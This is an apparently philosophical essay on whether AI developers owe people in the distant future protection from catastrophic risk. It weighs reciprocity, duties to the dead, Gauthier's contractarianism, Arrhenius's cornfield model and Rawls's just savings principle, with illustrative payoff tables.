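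### What would Dora have to do?

In Scheffler's infertility case, people miss the births that no longer happen, but being born isn't something Dora does for Anna. If anyone deserves credit for Dora's birth, her parents do.

Later generations could exist without continuing earlier ones' projects. Johann Frick, quoted in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, edited by Campbell and Torpman (2023), imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives, but it loses its history and cultural traditions, and children never know their parents. Nobody in that world could repay a predecessor by continuing her work, because nobody would know what the work was.

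So Dora has to act, as she does on O'Neill's and Thompson's accounts. It is less clear that she has to act for Anna's sake. A chemist in 2210 might finish the cure to earn a salary, without having heard of Anna. That seems unlike repaying a debt. But drivers don't usually think about the permission they give each other, and their exchange can still be fair.

A bigger difficulty is that later people may have good reasons to abandon a project. The heirs of a slave-owning planter had no duty to anyone to keep his plantation going. Thompson can reply that her argument covers only demands a person would be entitled to make, and the planter would not be entitled to make this one. But if Anna's project is the AI system itself, and Dora finds it dangerous, Dora may have to end the project she was supposed to continue as repayment.

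### A finished theory in return for a life

The risk Dora bears can differ in kind from the risk she imposes on Anna in return, but the two must be comparable in size. An AI catastrophe could kill Dora, while the worst she can do to Anna is ruin Anna's reputation and work.

If Scheffler is right that people would mind the end of humanity more than their own deaths, later generations may give earlier ones an enormous benefit by continuing their projects. But no single person provides that benefit. If Dora had never been born, Anna's work would have gone on much as before, whereas a catastrophe would take Dora's whole life. Defenders could instead compare generations, since Dora's generation together sustains what Anna's cared about, and Anna's generation endangers everyone in Dora's. The benefit and the risk might then be similar in size, provided that people would be as dismayed by humanity's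 end as Scheffler predicts.

Hanage gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that extinction is worst for the final generations, so people differ in how much reason they have to prevent it. If extinction came in 2230, Anna's work would already have been useful for two centuries, and she would lose much less than a young doctor alive then with nobody left to train. Later people's continued existence would then be worth less to Anna, so they would be giving her less in return.

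### Do we owe the dead a future?

If later people can complete what earlier people began, those alive today may already owe it to past generations to continue their projects. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue that causing human extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it. They argue that it would wrong the people who gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

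Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Jeff is very ill through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, gives him part of his liver and loses ten years of life as a result. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. He seems to have wronged Michael, although Michael is no worse off than he would have been if Jeff had looked after himself. Kaczmarek and Beard generalise that if someone goes beyond her duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, that person wrongs her by failing to promote that good. They compare the people who fought for democracy or freed slaves to Michael, and us to Jeff.

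In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) finds it unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that coming into existence can benefit a person.

She also denies that we betray anyone's trust, because trust requires a prior agreement and we have none with the dead. In her example, someone gives the neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen. She thinks they betray nobody. Kaczmarek and Beard, in a reply in Campbell and Torpman's collection, say that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust, because the giver trusted them to respond to moral reasons and this kind of trust doesn't require an agreement. But they say the betrayal may be justified, since giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice and perhaps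 too much to ask.

This uses the word "trust" very loosely. If every hopeful gift creates a duty to make the most of it, people constantly wrong their benefactors, even if they usually have an excuse. The argument is also stronger for Jeff than for us, since he presumably agreed to the operation and knew what Michael would give up, while nobody asked people born in 2000 whether they wanted anyone to die for them.

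Kaczmarek and Beard admit that their first paper was muddled about what it means for a sacrifice to be worthwhile. They now say that it is a matter of degree, so squandering the benefits makes a sacrifice less worthwhile than it could have been, but not worthless. A duty arises when the reasons are strong enough, which depends on how much difference we can make, how great the burden on us would be, and how far we would be willing to bear such a burden anyway. They therefore don't have to say how many centuries of democracy would be enough to repay a soldier who died for it. But their view also means that whenever humanity ends, some benefit is left unrealised, and only the burden of continuing limits the duty.

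Kaczmarek and Beard answer the complaint about existence with an example from the Cold War. Most people alive today feel grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war. Many of us would never have been born if one had happened, so we can't be better off than we would otherwise have been, yet the gratitude seems reasonable. They think the best explanation is that existing can be good for someone without being better for her than the alternative. They add that most people accept the reverse, that creating a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it. Their argument also requires only that failing to create happy people can wrong the dead, not, as Finneron-Burns suggests, that we must create happy people for those people's sake.

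The argument therefore gives Anna only an indirect reason to protect Dora. On this account, if Anna risks extinction, she wrongs soldiers and reformers who died long ago, and Dora's safety matters as a way of honouring them. The argument does cover one case that Hansson's test can't, in which extinction prevents Dora from being born. Many philosophers would still find it an odd explanation of why ending humanity is wrong. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, defends the view that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that dying out causes. On that view, leaving a scientific theory unfinished doesn't make a catastrophe that kills eight billion people any worse.

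An AI developer could cite the duty to the dead as a reason to build AI quickly. If earlier people gave their lives for medicine and science, AI that cured every disease might make their sacrifices more worthwhile than anything else could. However, slow development would only postpone these benefits. Some people would die without them, but the work could continue. If fast development led to extinction, it would end every project that the dead left to us, including those that had nothing to do with AI.

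### Harm before any catastrophe

The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon argued in 2025 that creating a means of extinction harms living people even if extinction never occurs. Scheffler's cases suggest why this could be true. If much of what people do depends on confidence that others will live after them, making that future less certain may weaken their reasons for doing it. For example, a student deciding whether to spend ten years training for medical research already has to ask whether there will be patients to benefit.

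If security is worth having in itself, this harms even parents who don't know about the danger. A man whose bank secretly gambles with his savings has less security than he thinks, even if the bet pays off and he never finds out. Parents who have never read about AI risk also have less security than they think, though most of them save for their children as before.

In 2017 McKinnon proposed a new international crime, "postericide", to protect present and future people. People would commit it by systematic conduct, intentional or reckless, that is fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. A court could therefore convict someone before any disaster happened. Applying the law to AI developers would still be hard, because a prosecutor would have to prove that their work was dangerous enough, and experts disagree about that.

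### Anna's choice with a return gift

If later people continue Anna's projects, her own reasons for taking care change. In the earlier ledger, fast work was worth 3 units to her and careful work 2. Suppose fast work carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity after her death, and careful work a 4% chance. Let *R* be the value to her of later people continuing her projects. She gets this value only if they survive, so fast work is worth 3 + 0.8*R* to her and careful work 2 + 0.96*R*.

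| Value of the return gift, *R* | Fast work | Careful work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 11 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 19 | 21.2 |

Once the gift is worth more than 6.25 units, Anna does better by being careful, even if she cares nothing for Dora's welfare. Her reason to avoid risking later people's lives gets stronger as she wants more from them.

The gift doesn't make the gamble fairer to Dora either. In the ledger, Dora inherited a benefit of 4 and a risk of 1, so she and Anna each ended up with 3. If Dora then gives up 1 unit to finish Anna's work, she is left with 2 while Anna has more than 3. Anna now owes Dora more, because Dora has both borne the risk and given something back. Dora's ability to give back helps her answer anyone who says that people with nothing to offer have no claims, but it doesn't give Anna any more permission to endanger her.

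The return depends on how later people live as well as on whether anyone survives. After a collapse, people short of food would have little time for Anna's theories. In a lasting bad order, rulers might force everyone to carry on their founders' project for centuries. The founders would then get all the continuation they could want, even though no one had a choice about providing it.

Developers might hope that AI systems would continue human work if people were gone. An AI could perhaps finish a theory of physics, which might satisfy someone who wanted only the theory. But a cure for cancer would have no patients to treat, and a town park would not serve its donor's purpose if nobody were left to walk in it.

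## If justice is mutual advantage, do future people have any claim?

Dora could finish Anna's life's work or abandon it, but she can't use that choice to make Anna behave better, because Anna has taken the risk and died by the time Dora can choose. Dora also gains nothing by punishing her. This matters because some philosophers think of justice as mutual advantage, meaning terms that benefit every party who can benefit or harm the others. If they are right, someone who can neither benefit nor harm the others may have no claim to justice.

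### Why Hume thought justice needs equals

In *Of Justice* (1751), the philosopher David Hume argued that justice exists only because it is useful. To support this, he imagined conditions in which it would be useless. If nature gave everyone more than they wanted, nobody would need property, just as nobody now owns the air. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, nobody would need contracts. At the other extreme, shipwreck survivors may grab whatever will save them, whoever owns it. Most people live between these extremes, where goods are scarce but work can produce more, and people favour themselves but can see the advantage of fair dealing. Heath and other philosophers call these conditions the circumstances of justice.

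Hume also thought that justice applies only between people who are roughly equal in power. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He wrote that we should treat them gently out of humanity, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing that we wanted. Rules of property keep the peace between people who could otherwise hurt each other, so someone who can take what he likes without fear gets nothing in return for obeying them.

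Dora is in an even weaker position than these creatures, who can at least plead with the people who threaten them. Sauvé (1995), in *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations*, reads Hume as holding that questions of justice arise only between people whose lives overlap. Hume did think that justice extends to more people as separate societies start to deal with each other, but trade and travel cannot bring Anna into contact with the people of 2200.

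### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier turned this line of thought into a detailed theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that people who care nothing for one another still have reason to be moral. He started from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent than if both informed. Gauthier argued that rational people would accept limits on their own conduct to avoid such outcomes. Farrelly (2004), in *Contemporary Political Theory*, reprints Gauthier's outline of the theory and a critique by the philosopher Allen Buchanan.

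The limits depend on where bargaining starts. If a man steals a farmer's harvest and then offers to trade, the farmer may have to accept, but he has no reason to keep the agreement willingly. Gauthier therefore required that nobody start bargaining worse off than if the parties had never interacted. This requirement, which he called the proviso, forbids people to improve their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's.

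The parties then divide what they gain by cooperating. Suppose Anna and Ben can use a workshop only if they share it. Anna would gain 10 if she had all the hours, and Ben would gain 20 if he had them all. These amounts are their stakes, the difference between the most each could get and the least each would accept rather than have no deal. Gauthier argued that the parties should choose the division that minimizes the largest concession anyone makes as a share of their stake. If Anna and Ben split the hours equally, Anna gains 5 and Ben gains 10, so each concedes half. Giving both the same gain, about 6.7, would make Ben concede two thirds of his stake and Anna one third.

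Finally, they have to keep the agreement. Gauthier thought it rational to do so if one expects others to do the same, because people who cheat whenever they would gain by it will miss many chances to cooperate. Suppose Ben gains 2, compared with acting alone, when his partner keeps her word and loses 1 when she cheats. He does better on average by cooperating as long as more than a third of his partners are honest.

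### Why the bargain leaves Dora out

The proviso doesn't seem to protect Dora, even though Anna gains 3 by leaving her with a loss of 1. Gauthier said that it has no force among beings who can't hope to cooperate for mutual advantage. Anna also doesn't gain through any interaction with Dora, because she would gain the same 3 units if nobody were alive in 2200. Sauvé uses similar reasoning to argue that, on Gauthier's theory, someone who poisons a river and inadvertently kills another person may have done no moral wrong, because morality depends on markets and people acquire property before markets exist.

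The other parts of the theory don't help Dora either. She adds nothing to what Anna gains, so protecting her would only transfer benefits from Anna to her, and Gauthier recognized no duties that do only that. Anna also can't make her restraint conditional on Dora's, as Ben can with his partners.

If justice is mutual advantage, people have a claim against a risk only if imposing it breaks terms that both sides would gain by accepting. Anna would gain nothing by accepting any terms with Dora, so Dora has no claim. This argument applies equally to a 1% and a 90% chance of catastrophe.

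### Can a chain of bargains reach her?

Gauthier did not accept this conclusion. In a passage that Gustaf Arrhenius quotes in *Mutual advantage contractarianism and future generations*, he points out that generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body". Everyone deals with people both older and younger. When Anna settles terms with her elders, she must consider that she will need similar terms with people born after her, who will need them with people born later still. If her cohort uses up everything it inherited, it will have little to offer the young people whose cooperation it needs in old age. Dora never bargains with Anna, but a continuous series of bargains connects them, and Gauthier expected these bargains to rule out ruinous policies.

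Sauvé argues that Gauthier's reasons for rejecting such policies fail. In Gauthier's theory people cooperate if others do, but if each generation saves for the next only if earlier ones have saved, none will ever start. Sauvé also points out that Gauthier measured a society's progress by its wealth, opportunities, lifespan and population density, but not by whether it could sustain them.

In *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice*, Heath replied to Sauvé that later people could punish a greedy generation by refusing to cooperate, as in his pension scheme. They could refuse even if cooperating would still leave them better off than being alone, because on Gauthier's view rational people would reject any unfair terms. Dora's safety then depends on whether later people would carry out this threat.

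### A cornfield and a fertiliser

Arrhenius tests the threat with an imaginary cornfield, shared at any time by four people from different generations. Each lives for four periods of twenty years, and each period a newborn replaces the person who has just died. If *x* people work together, each gets 2*x* and anyone who shirks gets 2*x* + 3. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 3. The oldest shirks, since nobody can punish him afterwards. The others keep working, because if any of them shirked, all cooperation would end. Someone who follows this rule gets 6 in each of the first three periods and 9 in the last, a total of 27. Someone who shirks from the start gets only 16.

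The people in the first period can use a fertiliser that raises the workers' return to 3*x* for that period but makes the soil useless in the fifth. If the soil never recovers, Heath's argument works, because the people who use the fertiliser would themselves lose by it. Cooperation would break down in the fourth period and then in each earlier period back to the first, as a pension scheme does when one cohort knows it will be the last. Arrhenius is wary of this backward reasoning, which in a well-known puzzle also seems to show that a teacher can't set a surprise exam.

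He worries more about the case where the soil recovers in the sixth period, because people then have a reason to keep cooperating through the bad years. His payoffs add up as follows.

| | Total without the fertiliser | Total with it |
|---|---|---|
| The four users, oldest to youngest (from the first period on) | 9, 15, 21, 27 | 12, 18, 24, 28 |
| The next three people born | 27 each | 22 each |
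| The person born in the ruined period | 27 | 24 |
| Everyone born later | 27 each | 27 each |

All four users gain and the next four people lose. Three of the losers share the field with at least one user and could stop working in protest, but they would only hurt themselves. The person born in the fourth period, for example, would reduce their total from 22 to 14. The remaining loser, born in the ruined period, never meets a user.

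Arrhenius shows that a generation can also permanently reduce what later people get from cooperating, as long as cooperating still leaves them slightly better off than refusing. The earlier generation could even make refusing worse. If later people get a payoff of 1 by cooperating and starve otherwise, they will cooperate, even though their ancestors got 3 without cooperating.

Heath could argue that later people would reject such terms as unfair. Arrhenius answers that this would be irrational, since they would end up with even less. If Heath instead appeals to an imaginary bargain in which all generations have an equal say, then later people are protected by that bargain rather than by self-interest. Arrhenius seems right, because Gauthier wanted to derive fairness from self-interest and so can't assume that people will insist on fairness against their own interests.

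### A device that harms nobody for 150 years

The chain is weakest against the long-delayed harms that Stephen Gardiner calls time bombs. Tim Mulgan's lecture *Rawls and the future* (2011) describes a version in which the act has no effect on the generations in between. In one of his examples, taken from Parfit, a society chooses the cheaper of two power plants, and radiation leaks out centuries later.

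Suppose a company installs a sealed device in 2026 that nobody can dismantle. It cuts customers' electricity bills for ten years, then sits harmlessly in the ground until it kills a million people in 2176. The customers benefit, and people born in 2050 pay nothing and face no danger, so neither group has a reason to demand better terms. If a twenty-year-old who helps install the device lives to ninety, they will die in 2096, when a victim who is ninety in 2176 would be at most ten. Those two could know each other, but most victims would be born too late to meet any builder.

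People born in 2086 could threaten to stop supporting the old, but doing so would only make the victims' own lives worse, as in the cornfield, and would not disarm the device. The people in between have no reason to fear such a threat, so they have no reason to pass it back to the builders.

A generation that expected to suffer from the device would dismantle it if that were possible. The chain would then prevent the deaths, but that generation would bear the burden of removing a danger that had benefited only the builders and their customers.

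Gardiner used time bombs to test chain arguments. Gosseries and Meyer, in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*, explain why he thinks the problem is harder than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Two towns that pollute the same lake would both be better off if both stopped. But when pollution harms only later people, the first generation to stop makes a sacrifice and gets nothing back, so stopping can't be in everyone's interest. The obstacle also comes from the order in which generations live, which no treaty or police force can change. In *A Contract on Future Generations?*, Gardiner concludes that attempts to link generations by a chain have so far been inadequate, and that philosophers must either rethink contract theory or design a new kind specifically for relations between generations.

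Mulgan notes that some contract theorists accept that we owe nothing to people in the distant future, though we may care about them and decide to protect them.

### People with nothing to bargain with

Brian Barry thought this result discredits the theory. People usually think justice matters most where power is most unequal, but on Hume's view extreme inequality makes it irrelevant. Hume mentions Europeans who threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in their treatment of Native Americans. He says their superiority tempted them to imagine that they had the same relation to Native Americans as people have to animals. This suggests their mistake was to exaggerate the difference in power. For Barry, the conquest would have been unjust even if they had judged the difference correctly.

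Buchanan raises the same objection about people alive now. Under what he calls "justice as reciprocity," only people who can contribute to the gains of social cooperation have a right to share in them. A woman whose disabilities have prevented her from contributing since birth would have no right even to minimal support in a rich country. If the view covers all rights, as Buchanan says it does for Gauthier, researchers who tested bullets on her would not violate any of her rights.

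Buchanan contrasts this with "subject-centred" justice, under which people have basic rights because of their needs or other characteristics, regardless of whether they can help or harm others. Dora will need food and safety as much as Ben does, so on this view being born later doesn't weaken her claim. The contrast doesn't prove that she has a claim, because someone who finds Gauthier's starting point compelling could also accept the conclusion about the disabled woman, though few people would.

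Buchanan also argues, without relying on intuitions about hard cases, that whether people can contribute depends partly on how others arrange cooperation. A man with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability might be a full member of a hunting band but count as incompetent in an economy built on written contracts. Choosing the more complicated economy may enrich able people and exclude him. That choice seems to be a question of justice, but justice as reciprocity covers only what contributors owe one another after the choice is made. The argument doesn't help Dora directly, because no redesign would let her contribute to Anna's economy. But if people can be unjustly deprived of the capacity to reciprocate, having that capacity can't be a precondition for being owed justice.

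### Is justice the whole of morality?

Defenders can reply that justice is only part of morality. Anna may owe Dora nothing as a matter of justice and still be wrong to endanger her. Hume's powerless creatures had no rights, but he thought humanity required people to treat them gently. In *The Limits of Reciprocity*, Schmidtz (2012) makes a narrower concession. He places reciprocity at the core of a just society but holds that any single principle is only one element of justice.

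Other moral duties could even protect Dora better than a right would. Weinberg explains in *Future People*, a review of Mulgan's book of the same name, that Mulgan divides morality into two realms. The realm of reciprocity covers members of a moral community, and the realm of necessity covers the physical needs of people outside it, including distant generations. In the realm of necessity, people should simply bring about the best consequences, with little room to favour their own projects. If an AI catastrophe threatened billions of people in 2200, this could require more of developers than any bargain would.

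Compassion is a less reliable protection than a right. In the volume that Gosseries and Meyer introduce, Dieter Birnbacher argues that motives such as love and compassion weaken when the people concerned are anonymous. If Dora had a right, a guardian could insist on it when the developers' sympathy ran out, instead of having only their humanity to appeal to.

Hume can give this reply more easily than Gauthier. In the chapter that Farrelly reprints, Gauthier holds that morality, not only justice, has no place outside the context of mutual benefit. He later said he hoped people would freely choose the emotional ties needed to support a contract between generations. But if Anna doesn't choose them, his theory gives her no reason to spare Dora.

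### When the harm from AI falls

On a mutual advantage view, claims against AI developers depend heavily on the date of the catastrophe. If it comes in 2031, nearly all the victims will be people alive now. Most of them belong to economies that supply developers with electricity, chips and customers, and their governments can close data centres, so they can bargain. The proviso then protects them from companies that profit by leaving them worse off. People born in 2040 will be young workers when today's developers retire, which gives them some protection too. The victims of a catastrophe in 2200 have no claim.

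The mutual-advantage view has a perverse consequence for the design of AI systems. Suppose one system has a 1% chance of killing a million people in 2035 and another has a 50% chance of killing a million in 2200. On this view, people have a claim against only the first risk. A company could therefore meet every claim by ensuring that its systems did no harm until everyone who could bargain with it had died.

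Few dangers from AI are tied to a single date like this, however. If a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing disaster each year, people alive in 2026 have their own reason to demand a repair, which would also protect Dora, but they would demand too little. The chance of disaster is about 4% over the next forty years and 16% by 2200. They would pay for a repair worth making to avoid the 4% risk, but refuse a more expensive one that only the 16% risk could justify.

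Advanced AI could also take away living people's bargaining power. Gauthier worried that medicine was making it possible to transfer more and more to people who contribute less than they receive. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply than humans, most people could end up in that position. If it also protected its owners from revolt, everyone else would be like Hume's creatures, unable to help the owners or resist them. Under the theory, the owners would then owe them nothing, even though they were all alive at the same time.

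## How does Rawls set duties to successors without an exchange?

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, tried to keep bargaining power out of justice. If justice were a bargain, people with nothing to bargain with would have no claims. He imagines people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, talents and aims in life from them. He calls this situation the original position and the people in it the parties. Each party wants as much as possible of the things that are useful in almost any life, such as liberty and income, but none can write the rules in his own favour, because none knows who he is. Rawls argues that they would guarantee everyone the same basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would allow inequalities of wealth only if these improve the prospects of the worst-off group, a condition he calls the difference principle.

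Someone who did not know whether she was Anna, who drives, or Carla, who cannot, would want rules that were fair to Carla. The parties don't know which generation they belong to either, but the veil may not protect Dora in the same way, because Rawls also assumes that the parties are all alive at the same time.

### Why the parties would save nothing

Rawls asks how much each generation should save for later ones, in the form of machines, buildings and education. Suppose, for example, that a generation gives up 10 units by saving and gains 30 by inheriting what earlier generations saved.

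| | Earlier generations saved | Earlier generations did not save |
|---|---|---|
| The parties save | 30 − 10 = +20 | −10 |
| The parties do not save | +30 | 0 |

The parties are 10 units better off if they save nothing, whatever earlier people did. The veil of ignorance doesn't change this, because whichever generation they belong to, its predecessors have already saved or failed to save.

In the first edition of his book (1971), Rawls rejected an assembly of every generation because it would stretch fantasy too far. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, thinks Rawls had good reason, because the principles under discussion would affect which of the participants ever came to exist, and it is hard to imagine negotiating on those terms.

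The difference principle doesn't help either, because later people can do nothing for the earliest and poorest generation, and saving makes that generation poorer. Rawls concludes that the principle would require no saving, or too little to establish just institutions, and that saving needs a rule of its own.

### From family feeling to a rule for every generation

Rawls's first solution was to assume that the parties represent family lines and care about at least their nearer descendants, so they would agree to save something.

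His former student Jane English found this unsatisfactory, for reasons explained in *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rawls had meant to assume as little as possible about the parties' feelings, and family affection is a large assumption. He also didn't say how strong this affection is, so nobody can tell whether the parties would starve to send their children to college or would only buy a cheaper car. Some people also have no children, and some children have no family to save for them. Gentile and Sacconi report that Brian Barry objected too, arguing that a principle of justice cannot plausibly depend on natural parental feelings. These feelings would give Dora particularly weak protection, since Anna's love for her grandchildren may not extend to strangers born in 2200.

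English (1977), in *Justice between generations*, also suggested a solution. The parties assume that everyone will obey the principles they choose, and "everyone" should include earlier generations. Rawls adopted this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and dropped the condition of family feeling. In that book, the parties must choose the savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. (The 1999 edition of *A Theory of Justice* contains both conditions.) If earlier generations followed the same principle as the parties, only two of the four outcomes in the table are possible. Either everyone saves and the parties get 20, or nobody saves and they get nothing.

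This may look like wishful thinking, since the parties still can't change what their ancestors did. Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, defends it with a well-known puzzle. A player can take only a closed box, or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that the player would leave the $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 can't put the million there, but it is excellent evidence that the million is there. Under causal decision theory, the player should take both boxes, because their contents are already fixed. Under evidential decision theory, the player should make the choice she would be gladdest to learn she had made, which is to take only the closed box. Mogensen thinks the parties should reason in this second way. If they choose to save, they learn that their ancestors saved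 too.

He argues that Rawls needs evidential reasoning anyway. The parties have to agree unanimously, and Rawls assumes they will because they are all in the same position and will reason alike. But one party's choice is only evidence of the others' choices, not a cause of them.

The first generation to save gains nothing from its predecessors, and critics say that Rawls's later account ignores that generation's point of view. Picchio replies that the objection is no longer convincing once the parties' reasoning is properly explained. The veil of ignorance at least prevents the parties from knowing that they belong to that generation and objecting for that reason.

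### What the just savings principle requires

The principle sets a different savings rate for each stage of a society's development. The parties find each rate by comparing what they would be willing to save for their children and grandchildren with what they would feel entitled to claim from their own parents and grandparents. A poor society saves little because saving is hard for it, and a richer one saves more. During this stage of accumulation, people save so that their successors can have just institutions and effective basic liberties. Once those institutions are secure, the society reaches a steady state in which justice requires no net saving, but people must still maintain the institutions and the material base that supports them.

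The goal is therefore a just society, which Rawls says need not be very rich. People may save more to make their successors wealthier, but justice doesn't require it. This limits what anyone can ask of the living. By contrast, in a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow that Mogensen cites, maximising everyone's welfare across time requires people to save at least two thirds of what they produce.

Rawls also holds that people should not count for less because they live later. If the living discounted later people, they would be taking advantage of their own position in time. This matters for delayed harms such as the sealed device, which a chain of bargains permits. A party who might turn out to be one of the device's victims would not want earlier people to have followed a rule that allowed it.

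### Heyd's objection and two replies

Rawls calls the exchange between generations "virtual" because it consists of adjustments the parties make when choosing the principle. *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* (2009) similarly argues that the original position can represent mutual relations between generations even though none exist in reality.

David Heyd objects that this is not reciprocity. As Gentile and Sacconi explain, later people cannot give anything back, enforce the principle, or withdraw their cooperation if earlier people break it. Heyd concludes that duties to the future must rest on something weaker, solidarity with later people, which depends on how much the living happen to identify with them.

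Heyd seems right that nothing passes between Anna and Dora, but it is less clear that Rawls needs an actual exchange. The veil makes the parties fair by hiding their bargaining power, and it works just as well if Dora has none. Heyd's alternative also has the fault that Barry found in family feeling. An AI developer who felt no solidarity with people in 2200 could say that Heyd's view gave him no reason to protect them.

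Christie Hartley's 2026 proposal bases the duty to successors on what fellow citizens owe one another. It keeps reciprocity but changes its meaning. Gentile and Sacconi distinguish comparative reciprocity, in which people exchange benefits, from noncomparative reciprocity, in which free and equal citizens show each other respect. Hartley relies on the second kind. Citizens of a liberal democracy recognise in one another an inviolability that no gain to others can override, and they know that the people who inherit their community will have it too.

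It is unclear how far this protection extends. An AI catastrophe would cross borders, and Dora may be born in a country that inherits nothing from the developers' democracy. The argument would also have little force against a government that doesn't treat its own citizens as free and equal. Hartley could reply that people are inviolable simply because they are persons, but then respect among fellow citizens would no longer explain why Dora has a claim.

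Andina (2026), in *Revisiting Ontology to Reshape Transgenerational Justice*, does not base justice between generations on reciprocity. She thinks reciprocity suits people who cooperate at the same time, and that acts whose effects cross generations need a "vertical justice". She describes a political community of past, present and future people. Future members cannot act, but present members can use them as a standard for judging their own decisions. This avoids Heyd's objection completely. Her account doesn't by itself settle how much danger present members may leave to later ones, and Rawls's question about predecessors is more useful for that.

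### How much risk would the parties want their predecessors to have taken?

Rawls wrote his principle for savings. He comes closest to discussing risk when he warns that voters may gravely wrong other generations by causing irreversible damage, and that such a vote is more open to question because the victims are absent. Applying the principle to risk goes beyond what he says but requires only a small change. The parties would ask what chance of destroying just institutions they would want every earlier generation to have accepted.

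Let *h* be the chance that a generation's activities destroy these institutions permanently, leaving survivors in a ruined society or under a lasting bad order. If every generation takes the same risk, the chance that just institutions survive *n* generations is

(1 − *h*)^*n*.

Fifty generations of thirty years each span 1,500 years. If the institutions face a 1% risk of collapse in each generation, they have about a 60% chance of lasting that long. With a 10% risk, the chance is about 0.5%.

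To see who gains, suppose a life under just institutions is worth 100 units and a life after their destruction is worth nothing. The risky activity, such as developing a dangerous technology, adds 5 units to each life as long as the institutions last. A person in generation *n* can then expect 105 × (1 − *h*)^*n* units, compared with 100 if nobody ever takes the risk.

| Risk per generation | First generation expects | Fiftieth generation expects | Generations that gain |
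|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 104.9 | 99.9 | The first 48 |
| 1% | 104.0 | 63.5 | The first 4 |
| 10% | 94.5 | 0.5 | None |

Parties who might belong to the fiftieth generation would hardly want each earlier generation to have taken a 1% risk for such a small gain. They might accept a 0.1% risk over fifty generations, since nearly everyone gains and the others lose almost nothing. But the losses keep growing after that, so no constant risk is acceptable forever. The parties would probably want the permitted risk to fall over time, much as required saving does. If the first generation took a 1% risk and each later one took half as much as the one before, the institutions would have about a 98% chance of surviving, however many generations followed.

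The parties have to compare prospects here, not only worst outcomes. The worst outcome is to be born after the collapse, which is possible at any risk above zero, so a party who considered only that outcome could not prefer a 1% risk to a 10% one. Rawls doesn't want the parties to rely on a single set of probabilities, though. Mogensen describes a cautious rule that fits this, under which the parties consider several reasonable sets of probabilities and judge each option by the lowest expectation any set gives. Expert estimates of AI risk are far apart, and parties who followed this rule would use the most pessimistic estimate they considered reasonable.

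Ord's estimate for AI, one in ten over a century, is about 3% over thirty years. If every generation took that much risk for a gain of 5 units, only the first would benefit. Developers could answer that AI is a single, exceptional danger that later generations won't need to repeat. One 3% risk in fifty generations would leave a 97% chance of survival. But the parties must want *all* earlier generations to have followed the principle, so they can't make an exception for AI alone. They would have to allow any generation to take a similar risk for an equally promising invention. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often such inventions appear.

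The example also assumes that each generation uses up its own gain. If each passed its 5 units on to all later generations, people in the fiftieth generation would have 350 units if just institutions survived, and could expect 212 on average if each generation took a 1% risk of losing those institutions. Parties who wanted only the highest expected total would accept that risk. But in Rawls's theory the basic liberties take priority over wealth, and justice doesn't require people to enrich their successors once just institutions are secure. A society in the steady state therefore could not justify risking those institutions by pointing to how rich its descendants might become.

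Developers have two better replies. The first is that many societies are still far from just, and AI might help them become just, which is the purpose of saving in the accumulation stage. The second is that AI might save the lives of people who are now ill. Since Rawls limits the sacrifices anyone can demand of a generation, a dying man could argue that justice can't require him to give up a likely cure for the sake of later people. In his discussion of savings, Rawls doesn't say where that limit lies.

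### Parties who know that they exist

The parties in the original position reason differently about extinction than about other catastrophes. Each of them is alive, so no earlier generation's gamble can have wiped out humanity before she was born.

Mogensen uses the parties' certainty that they exist to solve a different puzzle. How much earlier people saved affected who was born, so the parties might seem bound to want whatever saving led to their own births, however unjust it was. He answers that nothing they learn about the past can make their existence more or less likely, so it has no bearing on their decision. But by the same reasoning, they would also ignore the chance that humanity would die out before their time.

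In the earlier example, a person in the fiftieth generation faced fifty separate risks of collapse. If the danger is extinction and she exists, the previous 49 generations must have survived their risks, so she faces only her own generation's. With a 1% risk she can expect 0.99 × 105, or about 104 units, the same as someone in the first generation. Everyone who ever lives would then gain from the rule, so the parties would accept it, although humanity would have only a 60% chance of lasting fifty generations. They would reject the same 1% risk if the catastrophe left survivors. The extended principle is therefore more lenient about extinction than about collapse, because extinction leaves nobody to live with the damage.

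The parties would still refuse a 10% risk of extinction, but only because they might be among those killed. If AI instead made everyone infertile and nobody died early, no existing person would lose anything on the example's figures, and the parties could accept any level of risk. Rawls may not have noticed this problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he assumes for most of his discussion that the number of future people is constant.

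Mogensen discusses a similar case from Johan Gustafsson. Suppose the parties can choose a principle under which each generation consumes everything and leaves no descendants. If they choose it, they must be the first generation, since no other would exist, and they would enjoy as much as they could. The veil of ignorance doesn't obviously rule this out, because it only stops people from favouring themselves over others who exist, and under this principle no later generations would exist.

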